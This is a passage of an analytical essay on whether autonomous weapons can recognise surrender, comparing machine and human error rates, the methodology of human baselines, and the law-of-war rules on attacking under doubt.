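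The other reply is to limit the weapons' use. Arkin himself would confine them to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter, and to high-intensity wars between states. If commanders kept to a limited set of missions, officials could estimate the total harm as well as the rate. Schwarz and Renic give a reason to doubt that commanders would. They describe Project Maven, an American programme that uses artificial intelligence to suggest targets, in which a person may approve as many as 80 targets an hour. Armed forces that buy such systems to strike more targets faster will be under pressure to use them that way.

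### Errors that a whole fleet shares

Two forces with the same average miss rate can kill in very different patterns. Suppose 100 people surrender in each of 20 battles. If soldiers miss 5 percent of surrenders, independently of one another, about five people die in each battle, for a total of about 100. If a fleet of robots runs the same software, which recognizes every surrender except in freezing fog, and one battle takes place in freezing fog, all 100 people who surrender in that battle die and nobody who surrenders in the other 19 does.

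There are practical reasons to prefer the scattered errors, although someone who only counts deaths might be indifferent. If fog occurs on one day in 20, ten randomly chosen trial days would include no fog about 60 percent of the time, and testers would then find no misses. Killing 100 men who had all surrendered would also give other enemy units a strong reason to fight on. A shared flaw that made robots wrongly hold fire would be dangerous too, since an enemy who found a gesture that triggered it in one robot could use it against the whole fleet.

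But soldiers also share errors, because they receive the same training and orders and hear the same rumours about enemy tricks. The Apache crew who killed two surrendering insurgents in Iraq had received legal advice that could have misled any other crew. Trabucco and Heller describe American soldiers in Afghanistan who expected an attack and mistook women and girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. A shared fault in software also has one advantage, because engineers who find it can correct every robot at once. However, the fault may be hard to find if nobody survives to report the missed surrenders, and the corrected software needs new tests.

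Machine errors may also fall on different people than soldiers' errors do. Suppose soldiers miss 10 percent of surrenders whatever the person's condition. A robot misses 2 percent of people who raise both arms but 50 percent of those who can raise only one because of a wound. If one surrendering soldier in 20 has such a wound, the robot's average miss rate is 4.4 percent, less than half the soldiers'. The robot is safer for everyone else, but it is five times as likely as a soldier to miss a surrender by someone with such a wound.

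Heller holds that human and machine biases both lead to violations, and that what matters is how many. He asks what the moral argument against these weapons could be if their unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than the predictable errors of soldiers. One answer is that the wounded man still has a complaint of his own, even if others are safer. Someone can think this way without opposing autonomous weapons altogether. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend killer robots because of what they call the "non-aggregative structure of right" in just war theory, which means roughly that a gain for many people does not by itself justify wronging one.

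Soldiers' errors are also unevenly spread. Some soldiers are prejudiced, and the legal scholar Jens David Ohlin, whom Heller cites, points out that a machine would have no racial or religious motive for killing. Officials could partly answer the objection by requiring the robot to do at least as well as soldiers both on average and for each group they can identify, such as wounded people or people lying down. This would be stricter than the empirical standard, though it would not protect groups that nobody thought to test.

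### Comparing the machine with a bomb

Arkin and Heller compare an autonomous weapon with soldiers. Nathan Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in December 2025, also compares it with the other weapons a commander could use. Wood argues that the legal duty to distinguish lawful targets from protected people applies to attacks, and so to attackers, not to their equipment. Armies may lawfully use hand grenades, which cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. He therefore argues that limited recognition does not make an autonomous weapon unlawful in general. Commanders have to know a weapon's limitations and decide whether they rule it out for a particular mission. A very limited weapon might be acceptable when failing the mission would be a strategic disaster, but not for a routine task.

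Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Most people inside are soldiers, but usually five to ten are civilians, and Wood assumes the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. Wood expects it to kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. He concludes that if the bomb would be lawful, so would the drone, and that the commander would normally be obliged to choose the drone because it does less harm.

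A critic might object that the drone aims at those civilians, while the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and has no intentions. The commander aims at the command centre with either weapon and expects some civilians to die.

The example is weaker on surrender. The bomb gives nobody time to surrender, but the drone moves through the building, so officers who hear the first shots can put down their weapons and raise their hands. A drone that selects targets by uniform will shoot them anyway. Wood says in a note that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy combatant is impermissible. Autonomous weapons will therefore arguably need some minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, unless commanders use them in ways that avoid the problem, such as single strikes. The drone in his example, which he expects to kill every soldier inside, does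 not obviously meet that condition.

The drone is still an improvement on the bomb, which would have killed the officers anyway, but it may be much worse than infantry who could take them prisoner. The assessment therefore depends largely on what the commander would realistically have done without the drone. If infantry were available, pointing out that a bomb would have killed everyone is a poor defence of a weapon that shoots prisoners.

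Wood's evidence that machines can already recognise surrender is also thin. He cites reports about South Korean defensive systems that, in his words, "are claimed" to demand surrender and recognise several signs of it.

In an earlier paper, Wood and Umbrello argued that healthy, armed soldiers who cannot harm their attacker are already out of the fight, as with riflemen facing tanks in empty desert. Wood seems to have since changed his mind. In a note to the 2025 article, he calls this wider reading of the law "arguably incorrect" because anyone who is neither detained nor incapacitated can still choose to go on fighting. If the later view is right, an autonomous weapon needs much less information about the balance of forces, and its ability to recognise an expressed surrender matters more.

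### Whether any accuracy is enough

Some critics, several of whom Heller quotes, would reject even a robot that met the standard of perfection. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus says one could still oppose a killer robot that was technically perfect and might comply fully with the rules of war. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, held that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than people. He wanted a human to decide afresh each time. Amoroso and colleagues argue that no improvement in performance could outweigh respect for human dignity. *Programmed to Obey* (2025), a legal article, takes no position on whether machines can outperform soldiers, because its argument applies in either case.

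On this view, an attacker owes his target more than a low risk of wrongful death. Someone who understands what a human life is must consider whether to kill the target. Schwarz and Renic stress that the argument does not assume soldiers are good. They think flawed people can still grasp what killing means, and that lawmakers wrote the law of war for such people.

Heller first replies that the people who choose an autonomous weapon's targeting rules make the decision, not the weapon, and that they know it will kill. Schwarz and Renic answer that writing a rule without knowing whom it will kill is different from deciding in the moment to kill a person. They are right that something has changed, because the person who wrote the rule has usually moved on to other work and isn't watching to reconsider if a man drops his rifle.

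Heller also argues that if the objection were sound, much of ordinary warfare would be wrong too. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. Bomber crews at 25,000 feet never see the people they kill, and soldiers who fire a barrage aim at an area. Schwarz and Renic reply that the torpedo is not comparable with systems that use a much broader set of parameters to identify targets, and that a soldier who fires into an area still understands what he is doing. But that soldier makes no individual judgement about the people under the barrage. If his general understanding of the attack is enough, then the understanding of a commander who launches a robot might be enough too. If it is not, the objection also applies to artillery. A critic can consistently accept that conclusion, but it is a far more radical position.

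The hardest reply to answer is Trabucco and Heller's argument that if machines obeyed the law better than soldiers, a ban would mean choosing more deaths over fewer just because humans did the killing. Sparrow, in another article that Heller quotes, accepts that there would be a strong consequentialist case for weapons that killed fewer noncombatants, whatever other ethical concerns people had about them. A soldier who knows that he may have to surrender one day would also have an obvious reason to prefer facing robots if they missed 1 percent of surrenders and human attackers missed 15 percent. It would be strange to refuse him out of respect for his dignity.

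A critic can answer that a right still exists even if its holder would trade it for better odds. The soldier might also accept the robot only because nobody offered him a third option, in which a careful person decides with a machine's help. Heller concedes that he cannot refute the underlying premise and that people simply accept or reject it. Those who accept it need no deployment threshold for autonomous weapons that target people, though they may still want one for software that advises a human operator.

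The objection is somewhat stronger because soldiers can feel compassion. A soldier might spare a man whom the law allows him to kill, such as one too terrified to lift his hands. Heller replies that the law does not require compassion, that anger and stress do more harm in combat than compassion prevents, and that compassion itself can have bad results. Designers could reproduce part of compassion's effect by setting a low threshold for recognizing surrender, so that the weapon holds fire even on weak evidence. That would protect a man who makes a feeble or ambiguous gesture, but not one who makes no gesture at all, whom a soldier might spare out of pity.

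Critics who make a weaker version of the objection ask only for what they call "meaningful human control", which Wood, in another article, describes as requiring people to take part in the decision or at least oversee it. But having a person present does not guarantee much judgement. Someone who approves 80 targets in an hour has 45 seconds for each, and Schwarz and Renic themselves describe that kind of approval as mechanised. A rule that a human must decide would therefore need its own minimum standard, covering how long the person has, what they can see and how often they refuse.

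## How often people misread the same signals

There seems to be no published figure for how often soldiers fail to recognise a surrender. The nearest measurements come from experiments in which police officers or soldiers have only seconds to decide whether to shoot someone. In most of these, participants fired at 6 to 30 percent of the unarmed people they faced. The figure rose to 62 percent when officers had been wrongly told beforehand that a man seemed to be holding a gun.

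### Shoot/don't-shoot experiments

Participants in these experiments face armed and unarmed people and decide whether to shoot. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, sorts the results into four outcomes much like those for recognising surrender. Shooting an unarmed person roughly corresponds to attacking someone who has surrendered, but most of the unarmed people in these experiments are not surrendering. They may just be holding a phone. The experiments therefore measure how often participants shoot someone they should have spared, which is not quite a miss rate for surrender.

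The study designs vary widely. In *Examining cognition in action*, American infantrymen saw life-size photographs for one second each, 25 of someone pointing a weapon and five of someone unarmed. *Heart rate of fire* used realistic simulations. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 24 people faced live role players, and the unarmed ones had been told to obey every command. In *A Reasonable Officer*, Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2022) sent 122 Canadian police officers to a mock apartment building to deal with a drunk man who had broken the terms of his probation. The officers carried laser pistols and wore belts that vibrated or shocked them if someone shot them.

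| Study | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Examining cognition in action* | Photograph of an unarmed person | Infantrymen fired in roughly 20–30% of trials |
| *Heart rate of fire* | "Don't-shoot" scenario | Participants shot someone in 21% of scenarios |
| *Perception during use of force* | Unarmed, aggressive role player | 6 of 24 participants fired (25%) |
| *Perception during use of force* | Unarmed, passive role player | 2 of 24 participants fired (8%) |
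| Baldwin and colleagues | Call to an apartment | 27% of officers made at least one lethal-force error |

These figures are not directly comparable. Baldwin and colleagues counted officers who made any such error during a long scenario, and most of those officers shot a bystander who was holding a phone. The infantrymen had reason to expect a weapon, since five photographs in six showed one. Each man also saw so few unarmed people that a single mistake gave him an error rate of 20 percent. The passive role player comes closest to someone surrendering, but that study had only 24 participants, so the true error rate for such a person could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 27 percent.

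At least two experiments have tested how people respond to surrender. Alexander, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Oscillatory Neural Correlates of Police Firearms Decision-Making in Virtual Reality*, tested 27 British firearms officers and a group of novices of similar age. A virtual man walked into view with a handgun, a knife or a drinks can. If he was armed, he then either attacked or raised both hands, and participants had to shoot if he attacked or press a safety button if he surrendered, as fast as they could. They took longer to respond to a surrender than to an attack. The controls may explain part of the delay, because one response used a trigger and the other a thumb button. The officers shot attackers faster than the novices did, but Alexander and colleagues report no such advantage in responding to a surrender. They give response times but not error rates, so the experiment doesn't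 show how often the officers shot a man who was surrendering.

The other experiment tested the effect of fear. In *Shoot or don't shoot?*, 36 police officers faced suspects on video who either had a gun and fired it or had no gun and surrendered. In one condition, a cannon beside the screen could fire small plastic bullets at the officers. They were more inclined to shoot when the cannon was on.

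### Stress, expectation and time pressure

*The Impact of Acute Stress Physiology on Skilled Motor Performance*, a review that covers several experiments with armed opponents or cannons, also reports that police officers under high stress reacted faster, shot less accurately and fired on more unarmed targets. In an apartment scenario where heart rates reached about 150 beats per minute, officers with a stronger stress response made more lethal-force errors.

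Stress does not always have this effect, however. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, the threat of an electric shock made military personnel decide sooner and with less confidence, but they were no worse at telling friend from foe. Unclear images did make them less accurate, and also more willing to shoot, so they hit more enemies and more of their own side. In effect, they required less evidence to shoot when the images were unclear. A designer can prevent a machine from doing this by fixing its decision threshold in advance.

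People in real danger may also perceive less than people in a test. Baldwin and colleagues cite a survey of 157 officers recently involved in a shooting. Sounds had seemed fainter to 84 percent of them, and 79 percent had experienced tunnel vision. A soldier in that state could easily miss a shouted offer to surrender, or a white cloth at the edge of his view. Baldwin and colleagues also report average hit rates of 14 to 38 percent in real police shootings, against almost 90 percent on the firing range. Those rates measure aim, not recognition, but they are a good reason to distrust predictions based on calm tests.

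Expectation had a larger effect than stress in these studies. *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020) describes an experiment by the criminologist Paul Taylor with more than 300 serving officers. They listened to a recorded call about a possible trespasser and then met him on a large screen, where he quickly pulled a phone from his pocket. Twenty-eight percent of the officers who had heard only the basic call shot him, compared with 62 percent of those who had also heard that he "appeared to be holding a gun" and 6 percent of those who had heard that he appeared to be talking on a phone.

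Accurate information made the officers in Taylor's study much more restrained, which doesn't fit some researchers' earlier view that officers always err on the side of their own safety. The information they heard shaped how they read the man's movements. A soldier who has heard that the enemy fakes surrenders is in a similar position to the misinformed officers, and it would be useful to know how often he shoots men with their hands up.

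Trabucco and Heller describe two further biases. Gunners who expect to meet the enemy are more likely to take an unknown vehicle for an enemy one than for one of their own. People holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands, so a rifleman may mistake a phone or a rag for a gun when someone holding it tries to surrender.

Time pressure gives people a reason to fire early. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a study of visual training for police cadets, cites an experiment in which a suspect with his gun pointed at the ground needed 360 milliseconds on average to raise it and fire. Officers who were already aiming at him needed 380 milliseconds to shoot back, so an officer who waits for the gun to move may be too late. But the study also cites research on Norwegian police, who tended to hold fire in real confrontations until an attack had begun, so laboratory results may exaggerate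 how readily some officers shoot.

Trabucco and Heller report that lost sleep impairs visual vigilance, situational awareness and reaction time, and that heat and noise impair other military tasks. They also report that gunners are worse at identifying targets while doing a second task, such as listening to a tank commander. They do not estimate how often these conditions lead to mistaken attacks.

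Training can improve performance. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* found that teaching cadets where to look improved their decisions. The eye-tracking review describes elite officers who looked more and more at the object in a suspect's hand before correctly shooting an armed man. But in the apartment scenario, training and years of service had mixed effects. Baldwin and colleagues think better training could help a lot but do not expect flawless performance under stress.

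### Friendly fire and mistaken attacks on civilians

Statistics from real wars show that serious misidentification is common, but they don't give an error rate. According to Trabucco and Heller, friendly fire caused 24 percent of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War. It also accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed, or 77 percent.

Both percentages are shares of losses, so they depend on how well the enemy fought. If the Iraqis had destroyed another 100 American vehicles, the friendly-fire share would have dropped to 20 percent even though American crews had made just as many mistakes. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how often crews had a friendly vehicle in their sights and recognised it in time, which armies have little reason to record.

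Trabucco and Heller also say that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghanistan war. This probably refers only to casualties that American or allied forces caused, since insurgents' bombs killed a great many civilians and misidentification had little to do with most of those deaths. The figure also covers only known casualties, so it leaves out the civilians whom soldiers saw and correctly left alone.

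A miss rate for surrender would be even harder to calculate, because we know neither how many surrenders were missed nor how many were attempted. A soldier who did not notice a signal cannot report that he missed it, and one who realised his mistake afterwards may stay silent for fear of prosecution. The best witness, the person who tried to surrender, is dead. Investigators may also disagree about whether a man with a rifle at his feet had surrendered or was about to pick it up.

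### Three misreadings

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. Some reported that it was descending towards the ship. The ship's sensors had correctly recorded it climbing, so better sensors would not have corrected this error. Navy investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to fit new information to an expected story.

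On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport, and American forces expected another attack. They followed a white Toyota for about eight hours before striking it. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, but the people watching him interpreted his ordinary errands as preparations for a bombing and mistook water containers for explosives. The Air Force's inspector general later attributed the mistake to confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, among other errors.

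The analysts had hours to look and were not under fire. Less fear and more time may therefore not help people much if everything they see confirms what they already believe. The case also shows how easily a mistake can be recorded as a success. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff first called the strike "righteous", and the military admitted the error only in mid-September, after journalists had investigated.

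In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes the third case, in which he gave the order to fire. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. By his account, they were 20 hours into a firefight, had taken casualties and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They hit other Rangers and wounded two. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

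Despite this experience, Ramos opposes letting a machine decide. He accepts that software that combined sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome that day, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. But he thinks a person must decide in close combat on the ground, because a scene there can have several meanings. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He thinks more data will not close the gap between soldiers, who weigh context and infer intent, and computers, which compare pixels with patterns they have learned.

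Ramos's own case supports the first half of this argument better than the second. A system that flagged contradictions could have helped him, but the final human judgement failed, even in an elite unit with air support and good communications. Ramos could reply that a machine with the same reports would have made the same mistake, since they all supported the same conclusion. That is quite possible, so the case is poor evidence for either side about who should decide. His claim that machines are permanently unable to judge such scenes needs separate support. His view of where autonomous weapons might work first is surprisingly close to that of Heller, who defends them.

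### What a fair human baseline needs

None of these figures can serve as the human baseline for a particular machine, because the people studied did a different task from the one the machine would do. Artificial intelligence researchers also need human baselines, and they often report them poorly. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests of how well models answer questions about pictures. Of these, 52 gave no human score, another 28 gave a score without the number of participants, and only one mentioned a time limit. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) describes a claim that a program had beaten humans at classifying images, which was based on a comparison with one person.

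Kang and colleagues gave 960 picture questions to 153 people to see how much viewing conditions matter. Some saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked. Participants read the question either before or after seeing the picture.

| Time to look | When people read the question | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the picture | 68.7% |
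| Unlimited | After the picture | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | Before the picture | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models tested, 13 did better than people who had just a glimpse, but only six did better than people who knew the question and could take their time. Seven models were therefore better or worse than humans depending on the conditions under which the people were tested, which most reports leave out.

Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 percentage points when people had time to look, but only 1.8 points when they had a glimpse. If that carries over to combat, an order to watch for surrender will help soldiers much less when they see the enemy only for an instant. Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and giving them unlimited time as the standard condition, since this best matches how testers treat models. For a weapon, a better standard would limit people to the time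 a real encounter allows.

A fair comparison also requires that people and the AI have the same information. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists diagnosing difficult medical cases among the tasks on which AI has passed an expert baseline, but notes that the doctors were generalists who could not search for information. People can be at a similar disadvantage with pictures. On a test that involves finding small details in large images, participants in *HumanVQA* scored at most 61 percent, while the test's original report gives a human score of 99 percent. The *HumanVQA* participants viewed pictures at a fixed size on a screen and may not have been able to see the details.

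When people and machines are compared on recognizing surrender, the information people should receive depends on whom the machine would replace. If software would replace a drone operator, the operator and the software should judge the same footage. If a robot would replace infantry, soldiers should face the same staged surrenders in person and be able to use whatever they have recently learned about the enemy, because the robot's video would leave out information they would have in the field.

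Mortal danger is the hardest condition to reproduce, and shock belts and plastic bullets are only partial substitutes. Whether to use them depends on which standard officials have chosen. A test of what soldiers actually achieve should include fear and exhaustion, whereas a standard based on careful soldiers needs participants who are really trying. Cowley and colleagues advise testers to remove fatigue from a comparison unless they mean to study it. Testers have good reason to study it for war, because a rested volunteer poorly represents a soldier who has been fighting for 20 hours.

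A human baseline also depends on who is tested. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the machine. They would report the share of people whom the machine outperforms, which is more informative than a single average. *VISTA* (2026) describes a baseline for a set of computer games played by 486 members of the public, ten to a game. The baseline was roughly the typical number of moves among those who completed each level. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan research, used 24 hired experts, with at least two attempting each task, and counted only the best attempt.

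A machine can legitimately be compared with either a typical player or the best expert, but the two comparisons measure different things. Counting only players who finish would make no sense for surrender, because it would leave out the soldiers who missed the signal. The best score in a group also tends to rise as the group grows, so a machine could lose its lead over "the best human" just because testers hired more people.

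A team can be much more or much less accurate than its members. Suppose each of three soldiers would wrongly shoot a surrendering man 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. If any of them may fire, he is shot 27 percent of the time. If all three must agree first, he is shot 0.1 percent of the time. Real soldiers share expectations, as Ramos's snipers and machine-gunners apparently did, so their errors are not independent and requiring agreement would protect the man less. A machine might be a more independent check. In *HumanVQA*, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even with unlimited time, and the models missed many that people got right.

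The number of people matters as well as the number of trials. *EgoIntent* (2026), a test of understanding people's actions and intentions from short video clips, had three experts judge 320 clips. Three experts are too few to show well how much people differ. Testing a hundred soldiers on 20 staged surrenders each would give a far better idea of how soldiers in general perform.

Testers should also check that the official answers are right. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked 117 people to judge questions from nine existing tests, many of them about social situations. On average, participants agreed with the official answer 69.7 percent of the time. On a test that asked whether a remark was supportive, agreement was 45 percent, below the 50 percent that guessing would produce. If officers who design a surrender trial label ambiguous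 gestures by their own intuition, they may record a reasonable disagreement as a soldier's mistake.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks for most of what a reader would need to judge a human baseline. It covers the number of participants, their qualifications, how testers recruited them, how long they had, and any important difference between their test and the model's. A report on an autonomous weapon could use the same list and add the stress participants were under and the rules under which a team may fire.

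In Taylor's police experiment, serving officers all watched the same man with a phone make the same movement. Officers who had heard only the basic call shot him 28 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who had heard about a gun and 6 percent for those who had heard about a phone. A machine that shot him 15 percent of the time would do better than the first two groups but much worse than the third. A manufacturer who could choose the baseline after seeing the machine's score could pick one that the machine beats, so officials should specify the baseline before the trial begins.

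## What the law of war requires of an attacker in doubt

The law of war sets out what attackers must check before they attack and how they must treat people whose status is unclear, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate for soldiers or their weapons. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I. The United States has not joined that treaty, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

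### The treaty rules

Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat* (out of the fight). A soldier who never looked is not excused by having seen no raised hands. But if smoke hid the hands from any reasonable observer, he has not broken this rule, even though he has killed a man who was surrendering. This test is close to Sparrow's reasonable expectation standard. Criminal liability is narrower, because Article 85 makes such an attack a "grave breach", the treaty's term for its most serious violations, only if the attacker knew that the person was *hors de combat*.

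Article 41 doesn't specify whose perception counts when the attacker uses a machine. A more sensible test is what a reasonable attacker would have recognised with the means he could have used, because a test based on the weapon's own sensors would let an army reduce its duties by buying worse cameras. The ICRC adds an argument from Article 40, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. An army that sends out weapons unable to recognise a clear surrender or an unconscious soldier may violate that rule, especially if it uses them in swarms.

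Two other articles deal expressly with doubt. Under Article 50(1), attackers must treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether he is one. Under Article 52(3), they must presume that a building such as a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. Doubt about whether a soldier has surrendered falls outside the wording of both rules, because a soldier who raises his hands is still a combatant.

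Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible ..." that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats these as two separate steps. An enemy rifleman passes the first step because he is a combatant, but if he has surrendered he fails the second, because Article 41 prohibits attacking him.

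"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account, so the duty concerns the attacker's effort rather than the result. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, one draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military objectives. Britain objected that this absolute obligation was unrealistic, and the conference settled on feasibility. An attacker who fails to recognize a surrender has therefore not necessarily violated the duty, while a careless attacker who hits a lawful target may still have violated it.

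### American differences

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, report that the US Department of Defense's law of war manual denied that the two rules on doubt were customary law. Schmitt, a law professor, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, think the manual was wrong. The manual did forbid attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations", and it required decisions in good faith on the information available. Under a July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. This brings the American position closer to the treaty but does not settle how much information is enough to overcome the presumption.

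States also disagree about what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, some, including the United States, Canada and Côte d'Ivoire, take it as a request to talk, while others, including France, Belgium and Cameroon, take it as surrender. Testers could therefore calculate different miss rates for the same machine on the same video, depending on whether they labelled the video under American or French doctrine.

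### Why the rules contain no percentage

The negotiators discussed how much doubt should rule out an attack but never settled it. Schmitt and Schauss describe two amendments to Article 50 that the conference rejected, either of which would have made the rule more definite. Australia wanted the presumption of civilian status to last until someone had established the person's real status. Belgium and Britain wanted it to last until there were reasonable grounds to think the person was about to commit a hostile act.

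Read literally, the articles forbid an attack if there is any doubt. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading because states have always attacked some targets despite doubt. They find general agreement that an attacker needs, at minimum, more than speculation. Sari shows that national standards differ above that minimum.

| Source | How sure an attacker must be |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | Even slight doubt obliges the attacker to seek more information |
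| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful |
| Norway | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| United Kingdom | A person gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith, beyond mere speculation |

Only the Norwegian standard translates easily into a number, just over 50 percent. By itself, it would allow an attack on a man with a 49 percent chance of having surrendered. The formula that weighs the harm of each error forbids attack even at 1 percent if killing a man who has surrendered would be 99 times as bad as sparing a fighter. An army could meet a legal minimum and still accept far more risk than its own view of those harms would justify.

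A single percentage would also fit badly with a duty to do everything feasible, because attackers who are equally sure of a target can differ in what more they could do to check. Suppose two commanders are each 90 percent sure that a man behind a wall is still fighting. One could send a drone round the wall in ten seconds at no risk, while the other has no drone and is under fire. If they attack without looking, the first has not met the duty, but the second may have.

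### Certainty that varies with the target

Schmitt and Schauss argue that the required certainty should depend on the balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns. The more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express this as a condition for a lawful attack:

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > weight of the unintended harm × probability of causing it.

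The probability of achieving the desired effect has three parts: the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the chance that the strike kills, and the strength of the connection between the death and the result he wants. The probability of unintended harm is the chance of misidentification multiplied by the chance that the strike kills. A person is equally easy to kill whether or not he is a lawful target, so that last chance appears on both sides and cancels out. Let q be the probability of misidentification, E the value of the effect, N the strength of the connection (from 0 to 1) and U the weight of the harm. The condition then becomes

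q < (N × E) / (N × E + U),

which has the same form as the cost threshold for surrender.

The acceptable risk of misidentification can vary widely, as some invented values show. If U is 20, N is 1 and the value of killing an ordinary fighter is 1, the attacker may accept a risk of up to 4.8 percent. For a commander whose death would be worth ten times as much, the limit rises to 33 percent. If a deputy would take over almost at once, so that N is only 0.2, the commander's limit falls to 9 percent.

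Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formula mechanically. They offer it as a way to think about uncertainty and leave reasonable commanders to decide when they are sure enough. But the formula has the weakness Haque finds in all such balancing, which is that it permits killing someone who is probably the wrong person if the target is valuable enough. The ban on speculative attacks might prevent this. Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings in ideas from outside the law. That is a fair reply about what the law currently requires, but it doesn't answer his moral objection.

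They also describe an alternative by the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn, who borrows his levels of certainty from American rules on police searches. Corn would require only reasonable suspicion to attack enemy soldiers in a conventional war, and more evidence to attack civilians who have joined the fighting. This makes sense for deciding which side someone is on, but it works badly for surrender. A uniform is strong evidence that a man is an enemy soldier, but it doesn't show whether he has given up.

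The formula works better in this case. Schmitt and Schauss note that an attack on troops fleeing in disarray usually achieves less than an attack on troops who are fighting. By the same reasoning, shooting a man who is throwing away his rifle gains little, even if he has not yet clearly surrendered, so an attacker should need to be more certain before firing. To apply this, a machine would have to estimate both how dangerous the man still is and how likely he is to have surrendered.

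### "Reasonable certainty" and "near certainty"

The phrases "positive identification" and "reasonable certainty" come from military policy, though they sound like legal thresholds. American forces adopted "positive identification" at the start of their operations in Afghanistan and Iraq to turn the duty to distinguish into an instruction that soldiers could follow. Their rules of engagement defined it as "reasonable certainty" that a proposed target was a legitimate military one. Under a similar rule in the 1990–91 Gulf War, pilots could not release a weapon unless they had positively identified the target.

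The "near certainty" standard comes from a White House policy of May 2013 on counterterrorism strikes outside the United States and away from active battlefields. Officials had to be nearly certain of the target and nearly certain that the strike would not kill or injure non-combatants. Schmitt and Schauss stress that governments may choose standards stricter than the law for policy reasons. They also think the word "positive" misleads soldiers by suggesting a fixed legal threshold.

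Neither phrase has an official percentage. An engineer who programs "reasonable certainty" as 95 percent has made a policy decision, and the number may also measure the wrong thing. Sari cites the scholar Merel Ekelhof's observation that a single intelligence source can sometimes establish positive identification without showing that the target is lawful. For example, a drone operator may be certain he is watching the enemy sergeant he has followed all morning but not notice that the sergeant has just dropped his rifle.

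### What Sari thinks verification involves

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides the duty to verify a target into four elements. For an enemy soldier in a trench, they would work roughly as follows:

1. *Gathering information.* The attacker finds out who is in the trench and what they are doing.
2. *Assessing its reliability.* He considers whether the images are clear and recent enough to trust.
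3. *Legal characterisation.* He decides whether the law allows an attack on someone of that description.
4. *Individuation.* He confirms that the person he is about to strike is the one to whom the earlier steps apply.

The duty applies to the specific person or object under attack, not just to a category. Even if every rocket launcher is a lawful target, an attacker may still be unsure whether the shape on a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Sari finds the same principle in court decisions. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeals judges looked at who was present in each incident and refused to judge the attacks by the general character of the areas he had shelled.

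Verification must also stay current until the strike. The Norwegian military manual requires attackers who lose sight of a person to identify him again. Under the Danish manual, putting someone on an approved target list does not complete the duty to verify. Both rules are well suited to cases of surrender, since a fighter who disappears behind a wall may come out with his hands up.

Sari argues that nobody can therefore fully verify a target when activating a weapon that will choose its own targets. The operator can decide in advance which kinds of target are lawful, but there is no particular person or object to check yet. The weapon has to complete the verification or return the case to a human.

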